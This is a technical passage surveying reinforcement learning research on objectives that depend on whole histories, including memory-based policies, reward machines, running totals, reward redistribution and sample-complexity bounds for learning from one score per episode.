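*The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (Mutti, De Santi and Restelli, 2022) describes an agent that should explore two rooms as evenly as possible. It starts between them and has just enough time for two tours, each of which covers one room and ends back in the middle. Without memory, the agent can toss a coin each time it is in the middle. Averaged over many lives, it visits both rooms equally often, but it tours the left room twice in a quarter of its lives and the right room twice in another quarter. An agent that remembers its first tour can choose the other room for its second, and so explore evenly in every life.

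Memory never helps if only the average visits count. For any policy that uses memory, a policy without memory can choose actions at random with the same frequencies in each state at each step. It then has the same average visits and the same score, but it loses the connection between decisions within a life, such as going right because the last tour was on the left.

Mutti and colleagues prove that, for a single life, there is always a best policy that uses memory and no randomness. If that policy acts differently in the same state depending on what came before, a policy without memory has to randomise, and it will sometimes choose wrongly. They confirmed this in two three-state worlds. In the simpler one, a version of the two rooms, the policy with memory explored perfectly every time. In the other, where one state is hard to reach, both policies reached it equally well, but only the one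 with memory could then even out its visits to the other states.

*Convex Reinforcement Learning in Finite Trials* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result from exploration to other objectives, including imitating an expert, avoiding risk and learning a variety of skills. In an imitation experiment from *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, the expert spends a third of its time in one state and two thirds in another. Over lives of 12 steps, the best single-life policy matched those proportions exactly, while the policy tuned for the average missed them on some lives.

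The loss from tuning for the average shrinks as the number of lives grows. Mutti and colleagues derive an upper bound on this loss that is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of lives, so four times as many lives halve the bound. They also consider several agents that run the same policy at once. The agents can follow a plan with no randomness if they can share what they have seen. Otherwise they may need to randomise so that they don't all explore the same room.

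### Why a single life is harder to plan

Planning is fairly easy when the objective scores average visits. The possible averages obey linear constraints, and for objectives such as entropy, a standard optimisation method can find the best one efficiently. But Mutti and colleagues prove that planning for a single life is NP-hard.

Suppose a robot in a building with 30 rooms has time for exactly 30 room visits, counting the room where it starts. Its visits are perfectly even only if it visits every room exactly once. Deciding whether such a route exists is the Hamiltonian path problem, which is NP-hard even though the robot may know the building perfectly and always end up where it intends. If only the average over many lives counted, the robot could even out its visits by mixing routes that each miss some rooms.

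Mutti and colleagues use a different NP-hard problem in their proof, 3SAT, which involves deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. They also point out that a planner could treat each history as a state and work backwards as usual. But the number of histories grows exponentially with the horizon, so this is practical only for very short lives.

In some worlds the agent needs little memory. Mutti and colleagues note that remembering two steps is enough in their three-state version of the two rooms. But in their other test world, an agent that forgets any part of its history does worse than one that remembers everything.

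### Recent work on single lives

In 2025, Santos and colleagues extended these results to agents that run forever with discounted visits. They prove that in some environments a policy that uses a clock beats every policy that uses only the current state, and a policy that uses the full history beats both. In the two-room example, an agent with a clock can go left at the start and right at half-time. A clock is not enough if chance sometimes sends the agent into the wrong room first.

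A planner can't score an endless history, so Santos and colleagues cut it off after H steps. They show that the best policy for the shortened problem falls short of the true best by at most 8Lγ^H, where L limits how quickly the score can change as the visits change. With γ = 0.9 and H = 100, the bound is about 0.0002L.

Santos and colleagues then use *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method best known from programs that play board games. From the agent's current situation, the planner simulates many possible continuations, spends more simulations on the promising ones and scores each by the situations it visits. The agent takes the action that looks best, and the planner starts again from the new situation. This avoids working out in advance what to do after every possible history. With enough simulations, the method finds the best action at each step, and in experiments it beat the alternatives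 they tested. But it needs an accurate simulator, and because the general problem is NP-hard, it may also need a very large number of simulations.

Santos, Vital and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, account for the risk that a lifetime turns out badly. Their example is a robot that should explore three rooms evenly but may break down permanently on the way to the third. If it stays in the two safe rooms, its visits have an entropy of 1 bit. Suppose an attempt on the third room gives 1.585 bits with a 90% chance and 0 otherwise. The attempt averages about 1.43 bits, which is better than staying. Santos and colleagues score the risk with an exponential utility, the kind that Marthe and colleagues found allows backward planning. With λ = −1, the attempt scores about 1.26 bits, so the robot should still try. With λ = −5, it scores only 0.46, so the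 robot should stay in the two safe rooms.

An agent that maximises an exponential utility of an ordinary return needs to know only its state and the time. The exploring robot also needs to remember where it has been, because the entropy of its visits is not a sum over steps. But its objective ranks policies by their average score, with one score for each whole life, so its plan stays consistent over time. Santos and colleagues prove that tree search can get as close as desired to the best policy for such objectives.

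## Ways to recover step-by-step learning

The solar robot could not plan for its ten-unit target because its state left out the charge it had already collected. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (Rosas, Hyland and Polani, 2026) derives the Bellman equation from three conditions.

- *World*: the chances of the next state depend on the past only through some summary of it.
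- *Score*: a history's score builds up one step at a time, and each step's contribution depends on the past only through a summary.
- *Averaging*: the planner can average over chance one stage at a time, and can separate what the agent has already earned from the average of what is still to come.

When one of these fails, a designer can often restore the equation by adding information to the state or changing how the score is calculated. The whole history is always a sufficient summary, so the practical question for a fitness function is how much smaller the summary can be.

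### Remembering what the agent has collected

*Live LTL Progress Tracking* (Brindise, Langbort and Ornik, 2026) describes an agent that has to collect two keys, A and B, in either order. This is the task of collecting both kinds of item, which no Markov reward on the original states could express. Suppose the keys lie at opposite ends of a corridor of five squares and the agent starts in the middle. If it sees only the square it is in and always makes the same move in a given square, it can never finish. It has to go left in the second square to reach key A, and right in the same square to come back with the key.

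The remedy is to add a memory with four possible values: neither key, A only, B only, or both. The agent gets a reward of 1 when the memory changes to "both" and 0 at every other step. This reward is Markov, because the square, the move and the memory determine it. With γ = 0.9, the values in the middle square are as follows.

| Memory | Best move | Steps to finish | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | left or right | 6 | 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 |
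| A only | right | 2 | 0.9 |
| B only | left | 2 | 0.9 |
| Both | none needed | 0 | 0 |

The agent now has 5 × 4 = 20 combined states, and any standard planning or learning method applies to them. No policy that remembers more can do better than the best policy on these combined states.

The drawback is size. The number of memory values depends on what the score depends on.

| What the agent must remember | 5 items | 10 items | 20 items |
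|---|---|---|---|
| How many it has collected | 6 | 11 | 21 |
| Which ones | 32 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| Which ones, and in what order | 326 | 9,864,101 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

On a grid of 100 squares, an agent that has to collect 20 different items in any order has about 105 million possible states, each combining its position with the set of items it has collected. If the task fixes the order in advance, the agent only needs to track its position and how many items it has collected, which takes 2,100 states.

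### Rules that build their own memory

Choosing the right memory by hand is easy for two keys but error-prone for a complicated rule. *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) automates the choice. The designer attaches rewards to formulas about what has happened so far, and an algorithm builds an equivalent problem with a larger state and Markov rewards.

*Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the *reward machine*, which makes the memory explicit. It has a finite set of internal states, a rule for moving between them when certain events happen, and a reward function for each state. Here is a machine for the vet's rule that the cat should never miss two meals in a row.

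| Internal state | If the robot fills the bowl | If the robot skips |
|---|---|---|
| Cat has just eaten (start) | stay here, reward 0 | go to "missed one", reward 0 |
| Missed one | go to "just eaten", reward 0 | go to "rule broken", reward −1 |
| Rule broken | stay here, reward 0 | stay here, reward 0 |

These three internal states are enough whether there are four evenings or four thousand. The machine can also speed up learning, because the agent can learn about several internal states from one experience. An agent that picks up key A while holding nothing can work out that the same move would have finished the task if it had been holding key B.

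Designers often write the rule in linear temporal logic and let software produce the machine. The two-key task is "eventually A, and eventually B". Once the agent has key A, the software can shorten the formula to "eventually B", which then serves as the memory. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to train agents that can follow new formulas without retraining. One of its tasks is to visit an egg, a pickaxe and a door in that order without touching lava. An image of the grid shows where the agent is but not what it has visited, so the agent needs a memory with five values: one for the start, one for each of the three visits and one for failure.

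According to *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, the worst-case computational complexity of translating a formula into a machine is double-exponential in the number of basic events in the formula. If it grew as 2^(2^n), it would rise from 256 for three events to about 4 billion for five. Brindise and colleagues note that practical examples are usually limited to simple tasks, such as reaching one place while avoiding another.

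The agent also has to recognise the events. Most methods assume it can already tell from its observations when it has reached the egg or touched lava. Pannacci and colleagues consider this unrealistic for an agent with only a camera. They train an event recogniser along with the policy, using images and a reward of 1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 otherwise. Their agents do almost as well as agents with a perfect recogniser.

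Someone also has to write the rule correctly. *LANTERN* (Alinejad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the machine from a plain description. In its example, the agent should collect a key and a shield, then open a chest for a sword, and finally defeat a dragon. The language model produces five states in a line: start, key, shield, sword, dragon. But the description doesn't require the key to come before the shield. An agent that picked up the shield first would make no progress in this machine, so a faithful version needs a sixth state for holding only the shield.

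An agent may be unable to learn the task even with a correct machine. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2022), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that for some temporal-logic goals, no finite amount of experience can guarantee a nearly optimal policy. The guarantee is possible only when the agent's success or failure is always decided within a fixed number of steps.

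To see why, imagine a robot that should *eventually* get through a door. One of two buttons opens the door with a tiny probability at each press, and the other never does. A robot that keeps pressing the right button forever is certain to succeed, so its success depends entirely on which button it chooses. If the probability is one in a million, the robot needs about a million presses to tell the buttons apart. The probability might be smaller still, so no number of presses chosen in advance is always enough. A deadline of 100 presses removes the difficulty. Even the right button then opens the door in only about one in 10,000 attempts of 100 presses, so a robot that picks the wrong one loses almost nothing.

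### A memory the agent learns

The actor-predictor method trains two neural networks instead of building a machine. The *predictor* reads the history and estimates the probability that the agent will later satisfy the rule. The *actor* chooses actions from the current state and the predictor's internal features, which supply the memory that the state lacks. The actor learns only from the final score, so the method adds information to the state but does not spread the score over the steps.

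A theorem guarantees that a policy that uses only the current state and the features can do as well as the best policy that uses the whole history, under two assumptions. The predictor's error must be at most some ε, and any two memory values must lead to chances of success that differ by more than 4ε when the agent is in the same place.

The second assumption is hard to meet. Because the corridor is symmetric, an agent with key A and an agent with key B may be equally likely to finish from the middle. A predictor could then be perfectly accurate without distinguishing them, even though one has to go right and the other left. The features may still separate such cases in practice. In the experiments, a simple classifier predicted the true memory value from the features with about 99.6% accuracy on tasks for a simulated four-legged robot and 94% on a grid task.

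The grid task was to run one errand n times and then a second errand n times, for as large an n as possible. No finite machine can represent this rule, because n has no upper limit. Even with n capped at 15, the machine has 137 states. Four of five actor-predictor runs reached n = 9 and the fifth stopped at 1, averaging about 7.4. CyclER, a method that used the capped machine, reached 2, and plain GRPO with a memory network reached 1.

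The predictor may not be the only reason the actor-predictor method did well. The method also gave much greater weight to high-scoring runs, and when the researchers weakened this weighting, its score fell to 1 as well. They did not test GRPO with the strong weighting and no predictor.

The advantage was smaller in the robot task, where the robot had to keep visiting certain landmarks while avoiding another landmark and a second robot. The actor-predictor method earned an average reward of 0.091, compared with 0.072 and 0.057 for two methods that received the machine. But it learned the slowest because it had to discover the memory for itself.

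### Carrying a running total

When the score depends on the total reward, the natural thing for the agent to remember is the total so far. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) calls this the *stock* and lets the designer choose its starting value. For the solar robot's target, the stock starts at −10, and the robot succeeds if the stock is 0 or above at the end of the day. After a morning on the lawn and a clear midday, the stock is −10 + 1 + 6 = −3. If midday is cloudy instead, the stock is −8.

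| Stock in the afternoon | Socket (+3) | Terrace (40% chance of +8) | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | ends at 0, succeeds | succeeds 40% of the time | 1 |
| −8 | ends at −5, fails | succeeds 40% of the time | 0.4 |

Clear and cloudy skies are equally likely, so going to the lawn is worth (1 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.7. Backward planning now finds the policy that succeeds on 70% of days.

A planner that covers every possible stock solves the problem for every target at once. If an agent aims for a stock of zero and adds 1 for each apple, it will collect three apples when it starts at −3 and two when it starts at −2. Ávila Pires and colleagues used this method to train a single agent to finish the Atari game Pong with various scores.

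The stock also helps with CVaR, the average over the worst outcomes, which made the solar robot want to change its plan halfway through the day. The method goes back to work by Bäuerle and Ott in 2011. For a policy with total G, the average over the worst share τ of outcomes equals

the largest value, over targets T, of T − (1/τ) × (average shortfall of G below T)

Once the target T is fixed, the average shortfall is an ordinary history-level objective. In the solar example, τ is one half and the right target is 10. If the robot uses the terrace after clouds, it ends the day 8 units short with probability 0.3. The average shortfall is then 2.4, which gives 10 − 2.4/0.5 = 5.2, the same figure as before. If it uses the socket after clouds, the average shortfall is 2.5, which gives 10 − 2.5/0.5 = 5. Once clouds have come, the average shortfall is 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 with the terrace and 5 with the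 socket, so the robot still prefers the terrace. However, the planner has to search for the right target before it starts.

With a finite horizon and no discount, Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that this kind of planning can maximise the average of any function of the total. With discounting, fewer functions work, because the planner divides the stock by γ at every step to keep it on the same scale as future rewards. The objective must therefore rank outcomes in the same way when all of them shrink by the same factor. "Finish above the target" meets this condition, but "finish at least two units above the target" does not, because shrinking an outcome can reduce its margin to less than two units.

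In a task with no end, a planner can also put off a necessary action forever. Suppose a robot needs some charge, however little, and can plug in at any time for one unit. Waiting one step and then plugging in also succeeds, so the planner rates waiting as highly as plugging in. It may then wait at every step and never charge. Ávila Pires and colleagues rule this out by requiring that a small change in the distribution of totals changes the score by at most a proportionate amount. They leave open whether a weaker condition would be enough.

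### Maxima, means and other ways to combine rewards

Some objectives combine rewards differently and need a different recursion. An engineer testing drugs may care only about the best compound found, and a network designer may care about the slowest link. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how to write Bellman equations for such objectives. The planner still works backwards from the end, but it keeps track of whatever statistics the objective needs.

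| Objective | Statistics to carry | Update for a new reward r |
|---|---|---|
| Largest reward | largest so far, m | max(r, m) |
| Smallest reward | smallest so far, m | min(r, m) |
| Mean reward | count n and sum s | n + 1 and s + r |
| Variance of rewards | count n, sum s and sum of squares q | n + 1, s + r and q + r² |

For the rewards 4, −1 and 3, the planner works backward from the last reward and gets a count and sum of (1, 3), then (2, 2), then (3, 6), so the mean is 2. The variance in the bottom row measures variation among the rewards within a single history, so it is a history-level objective, unlike the variance of totals across histories. The planner cannot compute the median exactly this way because no fixed number of statistics is enough.

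These equations correctly score a fixed policy when each action has only one possible result. Finding the best policy is harder. Suppose an agent loses 10 points on entering a building and can then either earn 5 points once and leave, or earn 4 points ten times. Once the agent is inside, the short visit has the higher mean for the rewards still to come, 5 against 4. But with the entry loss included, the short visit averages (−10 + 5)/2 = −2.5 and the long one (−10 + 40)/11 ≈ 2.7. A planner that keeps the best mean at each state would therefore choose the short visit, even though the long one has the higher mean over the whole trip. Tang and colleagues' equation for the best policy assumes that one policy is best from every state, and no policy is in this example. Rosas and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring that adding an earlier reward never reverses the order of two futures. The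 maximum and minimum meet this requirement, but the mean doesn't.

When outcomes are random, even an agent that maximizes its best reward again needs to remember something about the past, in this case its best reward so far. Suppose it can choose between a certain 4.5 and a fair coin toss for 6 or nothing. If it has earned nothing yet, it should take the certain reward, since the toss is worth only 3 on average. If it already has a reward of 4, it should gamble, since the toss gives a best reward of 6 or 4, which averages 5 and beats the certain 4.5.

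Tang and colleagues tested several objectives on a simulated moon lander. Maximising the sum of rewards produced a smooth landing, and maximising the smallest reward produced a cautious descent. When they subtracted the variance from the sum, the lander stayed in the air until the mission ended, because landing brings a large reward and crashing a large penalty, and either one increases the variance.

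They also trained an agent to invest in 11 sectors of the American stock market so as to maximise its *Sharpe ratio*, the mean return divided by the standard deviation of returns. Its ratio on the test period averaged 1.12 over five runs, against 0.48 and 0.29 for two methods that convert the ratio into ordinary rewards. The standard deviations across runs were between 0.79 and 1.22, so the advantage may be luck.

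### A reward that changes as the agent learns

Memory doesn't help with a policy-level objective such as the entropy of average visits, but an agent can still use ordinary reinforcement learning if the reward changes as its policy does. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, repeat the following steps:

1. Estimate how often the current policy visits each state.
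2. Reward each state by how much the objective would rise if the agent visited it slightly more often. This is the gradient of the objective.
3. Find the best policy for that reward with an ordinary method.
4. Mix the new policy into the old one and start again.

Each round replaces a curved objective with a linear approximation that is accurate only near the current policy. For entropy, the temporary reward for a state with frequency d is −log₂ d, ignoring a constant that has no effect here, so rarely visited states give higher rewards.

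For example, a patrol robot might spend each life in one of three rooms, A, B or C. At the start of each life, it picks a policy at random from a pool that initially holds two copies of "stay in A", one of "stay in B" and one of "stay in C".

| Pool (A, B, C) | Visit frequencies | Temporary rewards | Entropy | Policy to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 1, 2, 2 | 1.50 | stay in B (tied with C) |
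| 2, 2, 1 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 1.32, 1.32, 2.32 | 1.52 | stay in C |
| 2, 2, 2 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.58, 1.58, 1.58 | 1.58 | none |

After two rounds, every room gives the same reward and no policy can improve on the pool. The last reward would be useless on its own because it makes every policy equally good. The whole series of rewards built up the mixture that produces the even patrol.

*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure as a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other the reward. It shows that many algorithms for exploration, imitation and constrained tasks are versions of this game. *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Zhang, Koppel and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that adjusts a single policy directly instead of keeping a pool, and proves that it still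 converges to the best policy.

The guarantees require the objective to be concave, meaning that a mixture of two sets of visit frequencies never scores below the average of their separate scores. Entropy meets this condition. A penalty on the variance of the return does not, so with that objective the procedure may settle on a policy that is better only than similar policies. Visit frequencies are also hard to estimate in a large environment. The method optimises the average over many lives, so the patrol robot in the example still spends each life in a single room.

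### Spreading a final score over the steps

An agent may have all the memory it needs and still receive nothing until the end. One response is to learn which steps mattered and pay for them immediately. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2019) introduced the best-known version in *RUDDER*. A neural network with memory reads a history step by step and predicts the final score at each point. The new reward for a step is the change in the prediction:

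new reward at step t = prediction after step t − prediction before step t

In the corridor, the predicted score might be 0.2 at the start, 0.6 after the first key and 1 after the second, so the agent gets a reward of 0.4 for each key. The rewards add up to the final prediction minus the first one. If the final prediction is right, the best policy therefore stays the same, as with potential-based shaping.

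In the ideal case, each step's new reward contains that step's whole effect on the final score, so the expected reward from later steps is zero. The agent can then judge an action by its average immediate reward. On artificial tasks with long delays, RUDDER learned exponentially faster than standard methods that pass value estimates back step by step. It also improved scores on Atari games, most clearly on those with delayed rewards.

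But the predictor can only recognise a good step if it has seen successful histories. *Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2022) therefore starts from a few demonstrations. It lines them up with a technique biologists use to compare DNA and protein sequences, and rewards the agent for reaching the events the demonstrations share. The agent mined a diamond in the video game Minecraft, which requires a long series of preparatory steps, though it rarely succeeded.

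Another successor, Zhizhou Ren and colleagues' *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021), fits Markov rewards whose sum matches the final score as closely as possible. It estimates the sum from a random selection of steps to save computation. The method works when the score is close to a sum of per-step rewards, but otherwise the fitted rewards can fail to distinguish success from failure. If an agent has two picks in which to collect both a and b, and all four possible histories are equally common, the best fit gives each item a reward of 0.25. Every history then totals 0.5, so the agent has no reason to prefer one to another.

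RUDDER's predictor does better here because it reads the whole history. Its prediction is 0.5 at the start and still 0.5 after the first item. The second item then earns 0.5 if it differs from the first and −0.5 if it is the same. These rewards are correct, but they depend on the first item. If the agent's state doesn't record that item, a and b each earn 0 on average, so the agent still needs to remember it.

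## The cost of learning from one score per history

RUDDER and its successors try to work out how much each step contributed to a final score. If the score is a sum of per-step rewards, learning from it is usually only moderately harder than learning from the rewards themselves, but with some other scores the number of histories needed can grow exponentially with the horizon.

### Working out rewards from totals

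Suppose a household robot does four chores a day. Each chore has a fixed reward that the robot can't see, and every evening the owner reports only the total.

| Day | Vacuuming | Watering | Tidying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 |

Between days 1 and 2, the robot swapped one round of vacuuming for one of watering and the total rose by 2, so watering is worth 2 more than vacuuming. In the same way, day 3 shows that tidying is worth 1 more than vacuuming. Since the total on day 1 was 7, vacuuming must earn 1, watering 3 and tidying 2.

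Real totals are noisy, so Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, estimate the rewards with least-squares regression. They count how often the agent took each action in each state, then find the rewards that predict the totals with the smallest squared error. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and vary independently, the standard deviation of a total over H steps can be as high as √H/2, which is 5 for 100 steps, compared with 0.5 for a single reward.

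The agent also has to decide what to try next. In one of the algorithms, it draws a random reward function before each episode, favouring those that fit the totals so far, and follows the best policy for that function. Efroni and colleagues prove that the agent's average shortfall from the best policy halves each time the number of episodes quadruples. The shortfall grows as fixed powers of the horizon and the numbers of states and actions, rather than exponentially. A simpler method skips the regression and uses the total to reinforce every action in the history, but it can need exponentially many episodes when good behaviour is hard to find by chance.

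### Covering steps without covering histories

An offline learner has a fixed set of records and can't try anything new. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) split the records in two. They estimate per-step rewards from the totals in the first half, use these estimates to label the steps in the second half, and then run any ordinary offline algorithm on the labeled half.

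The estimates may be accurate only for histories like those in the records. Suppose each history has 20 steps, with two possible actions at each, and the recorded agent chose at random. Each action at each step then appears in about half the records, but any particular history appears in only about one in a million. A learner that needed examples of the whole history it was meant to produce would need a very large number of records.

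Jia and colleagues prove that covering the individual steps is enough. The simplest case, in which the estimated rewards match every recorded total exactly but are wrong for some steps, shows why. If the recorded agent chose its actions from the current state alone, any two routes to the same state can have the same continuation. The errors along the two routes must then add up to the same number, or one of the totals would be wrong. The accumulated error therefore depends only on the state reached. Such errors have the same form as potential-based shaping rewards, so they don't change which policy is best.

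Jia and colleagues conclude that if step-by-step feedback works better in practice, the cause is probably the algorithms and not a lack of information in the outcomes. This inference relies on the theorem's assumptions that the score is a sum of per-step rewards and that the records cover the steps of every policy the learner might end up with. The records need this coverage because the estimated rewards stay fixed while the policy changes.

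### One more factor of the horizon

For Ren and Xie's algorithm, the records need to cover only the steps of the best policy. The algorithm searches for rewards and values that fit the records, and favours those that rate its current policy lowest. This prevents an action that rarely appears in the records from being rated highly by chance.

With rewards between 0 and 1, about H⁴/ε² histories are provably enough to come within ε points of the best policy, and in the worst case no algorithm can succeed with fewer. Both bounds ignore constants and logarithmic factors. The lower bound for learners that see every reward is H³/ε², which is smaller by a factor of 100 when the horizon H is 100.

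The proof uses a chain of H steps with two actions at each. The right action adds (1 + Δ)/2 to the total reward and the wrong one adds (1 − Δ)/2. The learner sees one label per history, either 0 or H, whose average equals the total reward. With H = 20 and Δ = 0.1, a perfect history has a total of 11, so its label is 20 with probability 55%. One wrong action lowers this probability by half a percentage point, and detecting this change takes on the order of 1/0.005² = 40,000 histories. If each step had its own reward of 0 or 1, the right action would earn 1 with probability 55% and the wrong one with probability 45%, and about 1/0.1² = 100 histories would be enough.

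In general, one wrong action changes the probability by Δ/H, and detecting that change takes about H²/Δ² histories. A learner that gets a fixed share of the steps wrong loses about HΔ points, so to reach an accuracy of ε it must detect a Δ of about ε/H. Substituting ε/H for Δ gives about H⁴/ε² histories. The same calculation for more informative kinds of feedback gives the other rows of this table.

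| What the learner sees | Standard deviation | Histories needed in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Every step's reward, 0 or 1 | about 1/2 per step | H²/ε² |
| The sum of those rewards | about √H/2 | H³/ε² |
| One label, 0 or H | about H/2 | H⁴/ε² |

Part of the difficulty therefore comes from how noisy the label is allowed to be, and an owner who reports the actual sum saves the learner a factor of H. In this chain, the first and last rows differ by a factor of H². The gap between the two general bounds is smaller because learners that see every reward face harder problems in other environments, where they must also learn what their actions lead to.

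The powers of H also depend on the units. Jia and colleagues scale totals to lie between 0 and 1. In those units, their method needs about H³/ε² histories, and the bound from Ren and Xie becomes H²/ε². However, Jia and colleagues also let a single step contribute the whole score.

Ren and Xie get the same main dependence on H when the learner sees only which of two histories a rater preferred, but they treat the rater's behaviour as fixed. If raters follow the logistic formula given earlier for choices between clips, and totals can differ by up to 20 points, the constants in the guarantee multiply the number of histories by about a billion. When one history is far better, the rater almost always picks it, so the choices reveal little about how much better it is.

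### When the agent gathers its own histories

An agent that explores can choose informative histories, but it can also get stuck. Chen, Jia and colleagues give an example in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) with two steps and two reward functions that the agent considers possible.

| | Candidate 1 (true) | Candidate 2 (false) |
|---|---|---|
| First step, either action | 0.20 | 0.00 |
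| Second step, action 1 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Second step, action 2 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Total with action 1 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Total with action 2 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

An agent that settles on candidate 2 chooses action 2 and gets a total of 0.39, exactly as it expected. It never has a reason to try action 1, so it loses 0.01 in every episode. If it could see the reward for the first step, it would discover the mistake immediately.

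The remedy is to choose the reward function and the values together, favouring the most optimistic combination that fits the data. Candidate 1 predicts 0.40, so the agent tries action 1 and finds that the prediction is correct. Chen and colleagues prove that, when totals lie between 0 and 1, this method needs on the order of C × H³/ε² episodes, multiplied by a measure of how complicated the possible reward and value functions are. C is the *coverability* of the environment, which measures how well the best possible set of records could cover the steps of every policy the agent might follow. This bound is within about a factor of H of the bound for a similar algorithm that sees every reward.

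### A combination lock

None of these guarantees applies to the objective in which every step must succeed. For this task, Ren and Xie give a worst case of about 2^H histories, which is about a thousand at H = 10 and a billion at H = 30.

Their construction works like a combination lock. The environment has a hidden code of H binary digits, and the agent enters one digit at each step. A step succeeds if its digit is right, and the history scores 1 only if every digit is right. Here are three attempts at a lock whose code is 101.

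| Digits entered | Which were right | Number right | All right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | first only | 1 | 0 |
| 111 | first and third | 2 | 0 |
| 100 | first and second | 2 | 0 |

A learner that sees which digits were right knows the code after one attempt, whatever the horizon. A learner that sees only how many were right can work out the code from all three attempts. Changing the last digit from 0 to 1 raised the number right, so the last digit is 1. Changing the second from 1 to 0 also raised it, so the second is 0. The single right digit in the first attempt must therefore have been the first. A learner that sees only the right-hand column has ruled out three of the eight codes and has no information about which of the other five is right.

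In the proof, the recorded agent enters random digits. Two possible codes produce identical records unless a recorded attempt exactly matches one of them. To guarantee an average success rate above 7/8, the learner needs at least 2^H/4 histories, or about 268 million at H = 30.

Each digit appears half the time in every position, so the records cover the individual steps as well here as in the chain. The argument that step coverage is enough fails here because it depends on adding up errors along a history. With a product, the learner needs records that cover the whole successful history.

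The result is a worst case, and it depends heavily on which agent's attempts were recorded. If the agent had entered each digit correctly 90% of the time, about 4% of its attempts at a 30-digit lock would have succeeded. One success reveals the whole code, so a few dozen records would probably be enough.

### A plain sum can hide a code too

Learning from outcomes can be exponentially hard even without the unusual discount that the lock's per-step form requires. Chen and colleagues show this for a plain sum of two rewards.

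In the example, the agent picks a direction in a space with d dimensions, without knowing which direction is best. The variable x measures how closely its choice aligns with the best direction, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. The first step earns (1 + x)/3, plus a bonus for an exact match (1/9 in the version below). The second step earns (1 − x)/3.

| Alignment x | First reward | Second reward | Total |
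|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.78 |

Each reward, seen separately, shows whether the agent is getting closer to a good direction, and about d²/ε² episodes are enough to find one. When the two rewards are added together, this information cancels out. Every direction but one has the same average total, so an agent that sees only the total can do little better than try them one by one. The number of directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, d, and there can be about 640 million of them when d is 100.

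This is consistent with the favourable result for exploring agents, because coverability is extremely poor here. Each direction leads to a different state, so a set of records must include nearly every direction to cover all the agent's options. An agent that sees both rewards doesn't need such coverage, because it can learn about the other directions from trying one.

### Scores that give partial credit

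Ren and Xie propose two coefficients to identify other scores that can be learned from outcomes. They assume the learner knows the rule that combines the rewards, and that the rule has the same form as in the Markov Reward Theorem, with a weight between 0 and 1 on the future. The rule must also respond smoothly to changes in the rewards.

The first coefficient, κ, measures how much information is lost when the rewards become one score. It is the largest ratio, over pairs of candidate reward functions, of their step-by-step difference to their difference in outcomes, with both differences squared and averaged over the records. For the lock, suppose two codes differ in every digit. Their reward functions differ at all H steps but give different outcomes for only 2 of the 2^H possible histories. The ratio is then H × 2^(H−1), which is 5,120 at H = 10.

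The second coefficient, χ, measures how much information is lost when the learner works backwards with the Bellman equation. In the lock, the value of getting a digit right is multiplied by the chance that all later digits will be right. If that chance is 1%, a difference of 1 in the reward changes the value by only 0.01. When the score is a sum, differences don't shrink in this way, and χ is 1. When κ and χ are both moderate, the number of histories needed grows only as a fixed power of the horizon.

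A large κ suggests that learning may be hard but doesn't prove it. When the score is a plain sum, moving a point of reward from the first step to the second can leave every total unchanged, which would make κ infinite. Ren and Xie therefore handle sums with a separate argument, which gives the same result as setting κ to 1. In another of their examples, a history's score is its largest reward, the last step always earns 1, and every earlier step earns less. The learner can't learn anything about the earlier rewards from the outcomes, but every policy scores 1, so this doesn't lower its score.

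Their "game over" example shows a more troublesome loss of information. The score is the sum of the rewards up to and including the first one that is zero or negative. An agent that earns 1, 1 and −1 has a score of 1, and so does an agent that earns 0.1 on each of ten steps. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether the agent met disaster at the third step or made slow, steady progress.

Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about scores that aren't sums. Their agent explores and gets one label per episode, good or bad. The label depends on a hidden quality z, which is a weighted sum of known features of the history:

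P(good) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The agent tries to get as many good labels as possible. The best policy may need to remember the past, as the solar robot did when it had a target. Yet the agent's average shortfall again halves when the number of episodes quadruples, and it grows only polynomially with the horizon and the numbers of states, actions and features. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) extends this approach from two labels to several grades.

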